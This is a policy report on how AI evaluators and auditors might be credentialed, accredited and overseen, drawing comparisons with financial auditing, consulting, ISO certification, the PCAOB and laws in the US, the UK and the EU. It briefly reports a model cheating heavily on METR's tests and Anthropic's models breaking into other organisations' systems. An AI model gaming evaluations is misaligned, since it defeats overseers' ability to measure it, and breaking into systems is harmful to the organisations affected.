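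The review's document search dates from November 2024, before the recent work by NIST and the Network and the work on AEF-1. The review relied mainly on academic databases and left out technical standards from ISO and the engineering association IEEE. Its figures therefore describe how researchers wrote about AI audits up to 2024. Commercial auditors may work more consistently than these figures suggest, but they publish less about their methods.

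### How financial auditors write things down

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts AI auditing with financial auditing, which has established tools, measures and expertise. For example, ISA 230, an international standard for financial audits, requires auditors to keep records that let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what they did and why. The Network gives similar advice on logs, but financial auditors must follow ISA 230 wherever it applies.

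Under ISA 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion, or refuse to give one if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole. METR did something similar when it disowned its three estimates but kept its conclusion about risk. It had to decide for itself how to do that, and readers had to work out what it meant, whereas investors already know what a qualified opinion means.

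Financial auditors also judge whether an error is material, meaning that it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. They often start with a threshold set as a percentage of profit or revenue. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent, partly because there is no consensus on how much extra help with a cyberattack is too much. Brundage and colleagues note that there is also no consensus on how large a change to a system should trigger a new audit.

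These standards don't ensure that auditors agree or do good work. In 2024, inspectors from the US regulator of company audits found that in about four in ten of the audits they examined, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors tend to pick risky ones. But they could make this finding only because the standards define what counts as enough evidence. Nobody could currently produce a comparable figure for AI evaluations.

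### Is it too early for rules?

Some researchers think the science is too young for detailed rules. In an undated draft on AI measurement, NIST doubted that anyone could develop a single meaningful method for measuring all of AI as it now exists, and proposed concentrating on basic research and the most pressing uses. Brundage and colleagues, who want more standardisation, also warn against locking in immature practices. A rule can remain in force after the models it was written for have been replaced, and developers can train their models to pass a fixed public test. Methods can also become outdated quickly. For example, METR's time-horizon tasks are already too short to measure the strongest models reliably.

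The opposite view is that rules come first and agreement follows. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as an active process of making things auditable. Auditors negotiate procedures that others will accept, rather than waiting for a settled science, and organisations then reshape their records to fit. This describes AI companies fairly well, since some of them will keep decent safety records only once an auditor asks for them. But the procedures may win acceptance without being accurate, and the public's comfort with an audited system is a poor measure of its safety. Verma and colleagues also cite Brian Pentland, who wrote about how audits turn something untrustworthy into a form that the public can be "comfortable with".

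The history of accounting shows both a risk and a benefit of codifying methods. American accountants had licences from 1896 and printed guidance on audits from 1917, but the accepted procedure didn't require them to inspect a client's stock. In 1938 the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of assets, including warehouses full of goods that did not exist. Its auditors had broadly followed the usual procedure. The next year the profession told its members to observe stock-taking and to confirm debts with the people who owed them. The early rules had left a serious gap, but because they were written down, the profession could see what to change.

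AI evaluators could separate rules about procedure from rules about measurement. Nobody yet knows the right way to score a model that cheats, so a binding rule on that would be premature. But evaluators could already agree to choose their scoring method before the test, also publish the results that the main alternatives would give, and keep the logs. Choosing beforehand matters because a developer might prefer the highest score for its customers and the lowest for its regulators. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering methods in advance for this reason, and the Network calls it best practice.

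The standard rule METR had before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol helped even though it did not produce an estimate METR trusted. Readers could see which estimate was comparable with those for earlier models, and they could tell that METR hadn't picked it after seeing the results. Evaluators would still need room to depart from their plans, since METR could hardly have predicted how much the model would cheat. They could explain any change in the report.

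An evaluator can carefully follow procedural rules and still use a test that measures the wrong thing. Finding that error takes a review by a second team with the same subject knowledge, and four business days before a release leaves little time for that review.

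## Credentials for auditors and accreditation for their firms

Readers who can't repeat an evaluator's tests can still ask whether the evaluator is qualified to run them, much as patients rely on medical licences. Several organisations now sell certificates in AI auditing, others certify how AI companies are managed, and the British government wants to build a profession around the work. But clients may still hire whomever they like, as they did for decades in management consulting despite its associations, examinations and ethical code. Some of the firms now moving into AI assurance are consultancies.

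### Why consultants never needed a licence

American consulting firms formed an association between the world wars, and Britain's largest firms founded the Management Consultancies Association in 1956. Institutes for individual consultants followed in Britain in 1962 and in the United States in 1968. The institutes created the title Certified Management Consultant for people who could show experience, good client references and knowledge of an ethical code. Consultants can still earn the title in dozens of countries, but few clients ask for it, and anyone can work as a consultant without it.

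Christopher McKenna's history of management consulting, *The World's Newest Profession* (2006), describes how the leading firms adopted the manner of a profession. Marvin Bower, who led McKinsey in the 1950s and 1960s, had been a lawyer and modelled the firm on a law practice. Matthias Kipping, in *Hollow from the Start?* (2011), called this approach "image professionalism". The large firms wanted the standing of a profession but were reluctant to give an outside body power over their staff.

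Muzio, Kirkpatrick and Kipping's study attributes this partly to the firms' size and partly to the state's lack of interest. Large firms chose and trained their recruits, and clients bought the firm's name rather than individual consultants' qualifications. A shared title would mostly have helped sole practitioners, who could have used it to present themselves as McKinsey's equals. Governments hired many consultants but never reserved the work for people with the title. An examination would also have been hard to write, because firms treated their methods as property and kept replacing them. British consultants gained a chartered title in 2021, this time with the support of the large firms' association, but that title is voluntary too.

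AI assurance already has some of these features. A study of AI auditors' skills by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly trained their own staff, because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. Evaluators, like consultants, also rely on their organization's reputation, so a METR report carries weight because METR wrote it, whatever diplomas its staff hold.

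Governments have a better reason to control entry to AI evaluation than to consulting, where bad advice mostly harms the client who bought it.

### What the AI certificates require

ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certificate in 2025. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. The table compares both certificates with the licence that American states give to accountants. The certificate requirements come from ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* and IAPP's *AIGP Exam*. The length and price of ISACA's exam come from *What is AAIA* by Training Camp, a company that prepares candidates.

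| | AAIA | AIGP | American accountant's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | An active audit or accounting credential | No prerequisite | A degree with accounting courses, and usually at least a year of supervised work |
| Examination | 90 questions in 2.5 hours | 100 questions in 2.75 hours, including a break | Four papers of four hours each |
| Price | $459 for members, $599 for others, plus $50 to apply | $649 for members, $799 for others | Over $1,000 for the four papers |
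| Keeping it | 10 hours of AI training a year | 20 credits every two years, plus $250 for non-members | About 40 hours of training a year in most states |
| What it reserves for holders | The title | The title | The title, and signing opinions on companies' accounts |

Both AI examinations rely on multiple-choice questions, some based on scenarios. Candidates don't have to test a model, find a fault in someone else's test, or write up a result the client would dislike.

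Neither body's exam page gives the number of certificate holders, so it is hard for a buyer to know how many candidates would qualify if a job required the certificate.

The AAIA's entry rule is odd for frontier evaluation because it admits an accountant who works in IT audit and has never trained a model, but excludes a METR researcher with a doctorate in machine learning who hasn't first qualified as an auditor. In Abbott's terms, auditors are claiming the new work as an extension of their own. They have a reasonable case, because people trained in audit know how to gather evidence, question what clients tell them and keep proper records, which many machine-learning researchers have never had to do. But a two-and-a-half-hour examination is unlikely to give auditors the technical skills the job also requires.

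The AIGP has a different audience. IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) lists compliance staff, lawyers, data scientists and project managers among its intended candidates, but not auditors. Many holders probably work for the companies that an auditor would assess. An AI company that employs certificate holders may well govern itself better, but the certificate is not evidence of independence.

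Three other bodies offer or plan something similar. Brown (2026) wrote in May, in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, that the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, launched about three years earlier, was still developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training. Shea Brown runs BABL AI, an auditing firm that sells its own auditor certificate.

ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit schemes for particular laws and certifies people to audit against those schemes. Its online training is free, which removes the suspicion that it offers certification to earn course fees, but the certificate mainly shows that the holder knows ForHumanity's own rules.

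The engineering association IEEE certifies people and organisations under its CertifAIEd programme, and trains assessors to check products. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These are important for a hiring tool, but an assessor could apply all four to a frontier model without learning whether it can write a cyberattack.

### What a holder can lose

ISACA has the clearest disciplinary procedure of these bodies. Under its *Code of Professional Ethics*, anyone can report a member who breaks the rules, and ISACA can investigate and penalize the member. ISACA's candidate guide for its older certificates (2022) lists revocation as one of the penalties, and its *Continuing Professional Education (CPE) Policy* (2026) has sections on revocation and appeal.

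The code also requires members to report to "appropriate parties" any significant facts whose absence might distort the results. The client is surely an appropriate party, but it is less clear that the public is. An evaluator with an AAIA who reported a finding to an AI company but let the company block its publication might therefore still comply with the code.

People who lose the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential can no longer use the title, but they can still audit AI systems. AAIA holders must keep the credential that qualified them active, so an accountant who qualified through a state licence and then lost it would lose the AAIA too. Losing the licence would be the heavier penalty, because it would also end the accountant's right to sign audit opinions. Holders of the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate, which lasts two years at a time, mainly have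 to keep up their continuing education credits and fees.

### Who asks for a certificate

The American defence department keeps a list of certificates that qualify people for its cyber jobs, and being listed can make a certificate almost compulsory for contractors. According to Training Camp's *What is AIGP* and its companion page on the AAIA, neither certificate is on the list. New York City's rules on hiring tools require an auditor who can be objective and has no ties to the tool, but they don't require a qualification. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms pay for yearly audits, requires auditors to have proven expertise and professional ethics but doesn't name a certificate.

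techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly ask for evidence that someone has checked an AI system. techUK is the British technology industry's trade association, and its members sell both AI and assurance. Even by its account, these buyers don't seem to ask which examination the checker passed.

AEF-1 requires no qualification, so at the frontier Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may assess them. They control entry strictly, but they are also the companies under assessment. The best argument for a credential that OpenAI had to accept is that it would take away some of that power. No existing certificate is close to adequate, because a test in governance or IT audit would not show whether someone could find sabotage in a training run.

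The certificates are therefore mainly products for sale, and ISACA's conduct fits this reading. About two months after launching the AAIA, it widened the list of credentials it accepts as prerequisites, as its *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* announced. An occupation trying to raise its income through scarcity would have kept that list short. By 2026 ISACA had three AI certificates, for auditors, security managers and risk specialists, each adding to a qualification the buyer already held, according to its *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*. It also sells review courses, manuals and a bank of more than 200 practice questions.

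Each step has an innocent explanation. British and Nigerian chartered accountants are as well qualified as American ones, so excluding them made little sense. Charging for a certificate doesn't make it worthless, since universities charge for degrees.

Voluntary certificates can also become important. ISACA started its general certificate for IT auditors, the CISA, in 1978, and many employers now list it in job advertisements although few laws require it. Muzio and others described this as corporate professionalism, in which a title matters because employers value it. It works best where many employers hire people for roughly the same job. Frontier evaluation has only a few dozen organisations, most of which recruit through research circles and can look at a candidate's published work.

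### Britain's plan for a profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government reported that the quality of the available certificates was hard to establish. It also found that no organisation accredited by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks certifiers, issued any of them. ISACA and the IAPP are American and would naturally look to an American accreditor, so their lack of British accreditation doesn't mean their examinations are poor, but it left British buyers with no British authority to consult.

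The government considered three ways to raise quality.

| Model | What someone checks | The government's view |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | An individual's skills, through a certificate or a register | Greatest potential in the near term, though it needs better training courses |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Too early; can be slow and expensive, and might suggest agreement on methods where there is none |
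| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Too early; few standards exist to accredit against |

The roadmap chose professionalisation over process certification. Its reasoning against process certification is persuasive, because METR's results for one model differed by more than a factor of twenty across three scoring rules. The roadmap also cites the Common Criteria, an international security certificate for computer products that typically takes six months to a year to obtain. Few AI models stay current for that long.

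The case for certifying people first is less obvious, because an exam needs settled content as much as a process certificate does. One answer is that ethics and general auditing skills change more slowly than test methods. The roadmap suggests beginning with AI auditing, which it considers relatively mature, and treating it as one specialty in a wider profession.

The model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets common standards of competence for cyber security workers and divides the field into specialisms. The government proposed the council in 2018, and it began work as an independent body in 2021. AI assurance may need longer, because cyber security already had a large workforce and well-known certificates.

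The first step was a consortium, which the government launched in June 2026, nine months after promising it. Its leader is BCS, the chartered institute for people who work in IT. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other founding organisations as UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society. There are two independent experts, and Emma McGuigan is the chair. The initial term is one year. The consortium has five groups, whose first-year tasks appear in BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*:

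- a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- a list of the information that assurers need from the companies they assess
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules
- recommendations on how to expand the profession and gain formal recognition for it

BCS expects people to show they follow the code by joining a professional register, which matters more than the code's wording. The roadmap distinguishes a certificate, which records what someone has learned, from a register, which admits people whom an authority has assessed against professional standards and holds them to those standards afterwards. A register can strike people off, but as long as joining is voluntary, someone who expects to be struck off can resign first and keep working.

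The consortium must also decide whether the profession includes staff who check their own employer's AI. Including them would give the profession more members and a wider career path. It would also complicate the code, because these employees can't comply with a rule against financial ties to the company they assess. Internal and external auditors in finance have separate professional bodies partly for this reason.

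The founding organisations are strong in standards, measurement and quality management, which suits a profession that will mostly assess products such as recruitment software and medical tools, but none of them tests frontier models as its main business. The Industry Advisory Group, which techUK leads, represents companies that build, buy and use AI. Consulting these companies is sensible because they know what information they can share, but they will be commenting on rules for the people who assess them.

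BCS has an interest as well, because it awards chartered status. It had already called for AI practitioners to register professionally, ideally with that status, and the roadmap cited this call as a sign of demand. This fits the pattern Larson described. At a conference in September 2026, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, compared AI assurance to medicine and law, and reported that four in five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification for AI (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). The figure comes from a survey of people who had already chosen to join a professional institute, and it concerns AI work in general, so it isn't good evidence that assurance firms want a licence.

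The government's economic aim may conflict with strict entry requirements like those of medical schools and bar examiners, which turn people away. It estimates that the British AI assurance market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, which would take growth of about 30% a year. The forecast is uncertain, and a techUK director spoke of six-fold growth in the announcement that repeated it. Growth on the forecast scale would require many new assurers quickly, so a government that wants it has a reason to keep the examination easy.

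By late 2026 the consortium had not published a code, a skills framework or a list of information needs. techUK's *One year on* (2026), an invitation to a meeting on 28 September, says all three are under way and that the sector still lacks a professional body and an agreed competence framework. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, released around the beginning of December, still describes the consortium as "driving work on the profession". This is within the consortium's own timetable, since its first year runs to June 2027.

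The government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is behind schedule. The roadmap set the first round for spring 2026, but at the end of September techUK was still discussing what the fund should support once it opened. The National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which will work on common ways to measure AI systems. If it succeeds, future exams for auditors will have more material to cover.

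### Certificates for companies and checks on certifiers

Accreditation of firms is further along, although it covers a narrower question. ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. To be certified, a company must set a policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

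The company then hires a certification body, such as BSI or Schellman. Its auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records on a later visit to see whether people do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

Certifiers also need checking. In Britain, the accreditation body UKAS reviews a certifier's files and sends its own assessors to watch the auditors at work. Accreditation bodies in different countries inspect one another so that buyers abroad can trust the result. The company pays the certifier that audits it, and the certifier pays the accreditation body that assesses it. DeAngelo's argument is more reassuring about accreditation bodies than about certifiers. UKAS works in fields from medical laboratories to construction, so losing one AI certifier would cost it very little, and the certifier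 has no other British accreditation body to turn to.

For example, Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman's accreditation came from ANAB, the main American accreditor of certifiers.

Certifiers had no international rules specific to AI until July 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006 was published. It adds to the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which bars them from certifying a system they have advised on. Certifiers must define what their people need to know about AI and show that they know it. This covers the people who review the work and decide on the certificate as well as the auditors who visit. The new standard also addresses how long an audit should take, which makes it harder to win clients by promising very short visits.

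ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't require certifiers to hire auditors with any particular certificate. A certifier can train its own, provided it can satisfy the accreditation body. Certifiers and accreditors therefore control entry, and no association of practitioners has a say. This resembles consulting, where the firm rather than the occupation decided who was competent, except that here an outside body inspects the firm, which gives it a reason not to send unqualified teams.

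A firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation, which is a large gap in the system. Buyers can check a firm's accreditation in UKAS's public database, but those who don't know to look will see the same standard named on accredited and unaccredited certificates. BSI (2025) presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, and noted that many of the hundreds of British firms offering AI assurance also develop AI. BSI has a commercial interest in this warning, because it sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and stricter rules help certifiers that already meet them, but the warning may still be right.

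Even a properly accredited certificate covers only a company's management system. Brown gives the example of a company that has excellent documents but uses a biased hiring model, which the audit would not catch. Anthropic had its certificate before its models broke into other organisations' systems. Schellman, the certifier, was not asked to predict what the models would do, so the break-ins don't show that it made a mistake. But a member of the public who saw the certificate might reasonably have thought that someone had been asked to make that prediction.

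A certificate is also easy to misread when the certified company is an auditor. The Big Four networks are building AI audit businesses, and BSI has certified KPMG Australia, which belongs to one of them. The certificate covers how KPMG Australia manages its own AI and doesn't show that the firm can audit other organizations' AI.

Brown thinks accountancy already has the standard that AI auditing lacks. ISAE 3000 is used internationally for professional opinions on matters other than past financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. It distinguishes between the party responsible for the subject, the practitioner who gives the opinion, and the people who rely on it. The practitioner must be independent and judge the claim against suitable criteria. A practitioner could test a claim that a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates, within a stated margin, but "the system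 is fair" is too vague to assess.

The standard also defines two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is the practitioner's opinion that the claim is correct, while limited assurance means only that the practitioner found nothing to suggest otherwise. Readers of evaluation reports would benefit from that distinction, since people often quote "we found no dangerous ability" as if it meant "there is none".

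If AI assurance became ordinary ISAE 3000 work, accountants would bring a licence, an ethical code and a disciplinary body with them, and much of what the British consortium is building would be unnecessary. The European audits of online platforms tested this approach. According to Brown, the European Commission based its audit method on ISAE 3000, and the Big Four handled procedural questions well but struggled to judge how the platforms' algorithms behaved. There were hardly any accepted criteria, so each firm had to write its own. Brown adds that the firms with the best technical skills often lack training in assurance, and vice versa. His firm lobbied for the Commission's approach and would gain if others adopted it, but his criticism of the approach runs against that interest.

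### Firms that write their own rules

Some newer firms have written their own criteria for which assurance providers deserve trust. AIQA Global, a Chicago company that rates how well businesses govern their AI, set out its "Chicago Principles" in *Six Principles Define What Makes AI Governance Assurance Worthy of Public Trust* (2026). Under these principles, an assurance provider should be independent, measurable, auditable, comparable, continuously updated and accountable. Anyone may use the principles free of charge, and AIQA's chairman, James Malackowski, said they were "not AIQA's competitive moat".

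Several of them are good. A qualified outsider should be able to reproduce the conclusion from the documents, which most frontier evaluations don't allow. The company's claim to be filling a gap is weaker. It said that no public standard had defined what makes AI assurance credible, but ISO/IEC 42006 had been published ten months earlier and AEF-1 nearly six months earlier.

The principles also suit AIQA's product, a score based on 250 data points. They call for scores on a consistent scale and for evidence rather than "opinion or narrative attestation". METR's reports would do poorly on both criteria, because their most useful parts often explain carefully why a number can't be trusted. A firm that produces scores could easily satisfy the principle of comparability, even if its scores measured the wrong thing.

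The independence principle is harder for AIQA to meet. It requires providers to be free of "commercial or governance entanglement" with the organisations they evaluate, yet the announcement names the law firm Vedder as AIQA's first commercial client. If Vedder pays AIQA to rate it, AIQA meets the principle only if a fee doesn't count as an entanglement. The announcement lists credit ratings among the precedents for the principles. The last principle requires independent oversight of providers' methods, but the announcement doesn't name anyone outside the company who oversees AIQA's.

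## Legal recognition, public registers and oversight of auditors

AIQA has no outside overseer, which is not unusual. Until 2002, the American firms that audited listed companies mostly checked one another through peer review. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a favourable report. Andersen published the report in January 2002, a month after its client Enron had filed for bankruptcy. By the end of July, Congress had made a public body responsible for checking auditors.

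Governments have only begun to do anything similar for AI. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, California will keep a public register of AI auditors, and the European Union is working out how to score outside evaluators of the most powerful models. Under rules like these, someone other than an AI company could decide who is fit to assess that company.

### What changed after Enron

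Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. When partners met in February 2001 to decide whether to keep the client, they thought the fees might reach $100 million a year. Enron still brought in well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but individuals at the firm came under pressure. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's internal accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off its work for Enron.

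Consulting made it easier for companies to put pressure on their auditors. A company that dislikes an audit finding can't easily dismiss its auditor, because investors would ask why, but it can quietly buy less consulting. How often this affects an audit is disputed. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of having managed their reported profits. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam (2002) found no link between consulting fees and whether auditors warned that a client might fail.

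The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an audit firm from selling its audit clients eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. The firm can still sell a client tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The partner in charge of the audit has to hand over the account after five years. If a company hires its chief executive or finance chief from the audit team, the firm can't audit that company for the next year.

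The client still pays the auditor, but a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, now hires the firm and sets its fee. This is a modest change compared with the Gujarat trial, where plants had no say in either decision. Independent directors have less to hide than a finance chief, but they still want the share price to hold up.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. A firm must register with the Board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The Board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. It can fine a firm, ban an individual accountant or cancel a registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after hundreds of staff shared answers to internal training exams.

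Listed companies pay a compulsory levy to fund the Board, which oversees auditors, but each company still pays its own auditor. A similar levy to fund oversight of AI evaluators would cost much less than pooled funding of the evaluations themselves.

### Whether inspection improved audits

Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from auditors outside the United States. When foreign companies list their shares in New York, their local auditors have to register with the Board, but for years some governments, including China's, refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the inspectors could reach with auditors they couldn't. The two groups did not differ noticeably before inspections began. Afterward, auditors subject to inspection became more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report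 weaknesses in its financial controls. The prospect of inspection seems to have made auditors more willing to report problems.

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) that share prices reacted more strongly to surprises in companies' earnings once the Board began overseeing their auditors. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, though it doesn't prove that the figures had improved.

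Some of the improvement in audit quality after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act came from firms leaving the business. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small firms that stopped auditing listed companies in the years after the act, and found that they had generally done worse work than the small firms that stayed. If many organisations stopped evaluating AI, some risks would go untested.

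Inspection has limits. The Board's inspectors still find that a large share of the audits they examine lack enough evidence. By law, the Board keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls confidential for a year, and publishes them only if the firm fails to deal with them. Inspectors can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Board planned to examine. One Board employee brought some of the information when he moved to KPMG, and another leaked more while hoping for a job there. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over the lists and cheating in its training exams.

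A public overseer also depends on political support. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The proposal failed in the Senate because of a rule limiting what a budget bill may contain.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City's council passed in 2021, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for jobs and promotions. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

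Under the city's rules, an independent auditor is someone capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rules exclude anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, anyone who works for the employer or the software vendor during the audit, and anyone with a significant financial interest in either. Neither a fee for the audit nor an earlier job with either company disqualifies an auditor. Auditors need no qualification. The city keeps no list of auditors from which it could remove a bad one, and it fines employers rather than auditors.

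The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates,

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. In an invented example, a tool screens 500 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
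|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 150 | 36 | 24% | 0.80 |
| Black men | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 50 | 8 | 16% | 0.53 |

The tool selects 80 of the 300 men (26.7%) and 44 of the 200 women (22%), which gives women an impact ratio of about 0.83. Federal guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so an audit by sex alone would have found no warning sign. A breakdown by race and sex shows that the tool selects Black women about half as often as white men, but selecting only two more Black women would have raised their ratio from 0.53 to 0.67.

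An employer that published this table would have complied with Local Law 144. The law has no pass mark and doesn't require anyone to stop using a biased tool, though a rejected candidate could cite the figures in a discrimination claim. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the rules cover only tools that outweigh every other factor in a decision, overrule a person, or decide alone. An employer that believes its recruiters make the final decision can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders can't see whether the recruiters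 ever disagree with the software.

In *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about what made someone a legitimate auditor. The law had created a market for audits but had not established auditing as an occupation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes the law as apparently too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

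Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

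A complaints system was unlikely to work for automated hiring, because candidates who get a rejection email usually can't tell that a program sent it. The accounting Board inspects audit firms without waiting for complaints from investors, who haven't seen the audits.

### Rules for AI evaluators since 2025

The newer rules pay more attention to the auditor than Local Law 144 does. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has set out terms for auditors. So have California, in two laws signed on 9 September 2026, and the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September.

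| Rule | Who may do the work | Who chooses and pays | What the assessor must disclose | Who can remove an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scoring proposal | Evaluators with enough expertise and independence | The developer | Presumably whatever the AI Office needs to work out a score | Nobody, though a low score could put developers off |
| California's register (AB 1405) | Anyone who registers | The company that wants the audit | Certifications, services and procedures to the state; the audit report to the company | The state's Government Operations Agency |
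| California's verification organisations (SB 813) | Auditors that the agency designates as expert | The company, on terms that don't depend on the result | Methods, and relevant changes in governance and funding, every year | The agency, which can suspend or end the designation |
| White House Accord | Any "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Each company | Reports to a committee of the company's board | Nobody |

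### Europe's scoring proposal

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful models. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can show compliance, and it normally calls for qualified, independent external evaluators. The AI Office therefore needs a way to decide who is qualified and independent. It presented a proposal to 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. On 21 October it published its response and a summary, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

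The office wants to score evaluators on expertise and independence. Evaluators should know the subject, such as biology or hacking, be able to run an evaluation, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants asked the office to clarify the scoring and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The office says its views may change as the field develops, and it mentions publishing only parts of the system.

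Under AEF-1, control disqualifies an evaluator, and any weaker tie only has to be declared. A score would allow penalties in between, so an evaluator that takes free tokens from a developer could lose a few points without failing. But a single total could hide a serious weakness. An excellent biology team with a large contract from the developer might get the same total as a mediocre team with no ties, though a reader would want to treat their reports very differently. The office could avoid this by setting a minimum on each scale and publishing the two scores separately.

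The level of the minimum qualifications also matters because the Code excuses a developer that has searched and failed to find a qualified evaluator. If the AI Office demands too much, developers can truthfully report that nobody qualifies, but if it demands too little, they can hire almost anyone. The European think tank interface argued in a position statement on the draft code for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search. It also asked for an accreditation scheme, which would settle who qualifies before a developer began its search.

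Evaluators had a large part in shaping the criteria. The AI Office chose workshop participants partly for their experience of evaluating general-purpose models, so many of them will presumably be scored. The office has little alternative, since few other people know the subject, but it may not be an entirely detached judge. It has a contract with METR, for example, and could end up scoring an organisation that it pays. According to its call for participants, the European Commission excluded from the workshop the separate requirements for its own scientific panel and for independent experts it may appoint. Developers don't choose those experts, so they may be the more independent check.

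Fines under the AI Act fall on developers. A careless evaluator would suffer only if developers stopped hiring it, which they would have reason to do once the AI Office rejected its reports.

### California's two laws

AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a more select group above it, the independent verification organisations. Both cover audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. This definition probably leaves out much of what evaluators do. METR's estimate of a model's time horizon, for example, tests the model rather than a company's controls. But California already requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an outsider who checked whether Anthropic had followed its framework might well be doing a covered audit.

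From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, applicants must list their services, their certifications, the laws they audit against, and a standard procedure that refers to published standards such as those of ISO or NIST. They don't have to pass an exam or hold any particular certificate. The register will therefore be useful for finding out who claims to be an auditor and what they claim to do, but not for judging how well they do it.

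AB 1405's independence rules are much stricter than New York City's. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't take on an audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company during the audit. Mondaq adds that they can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months.

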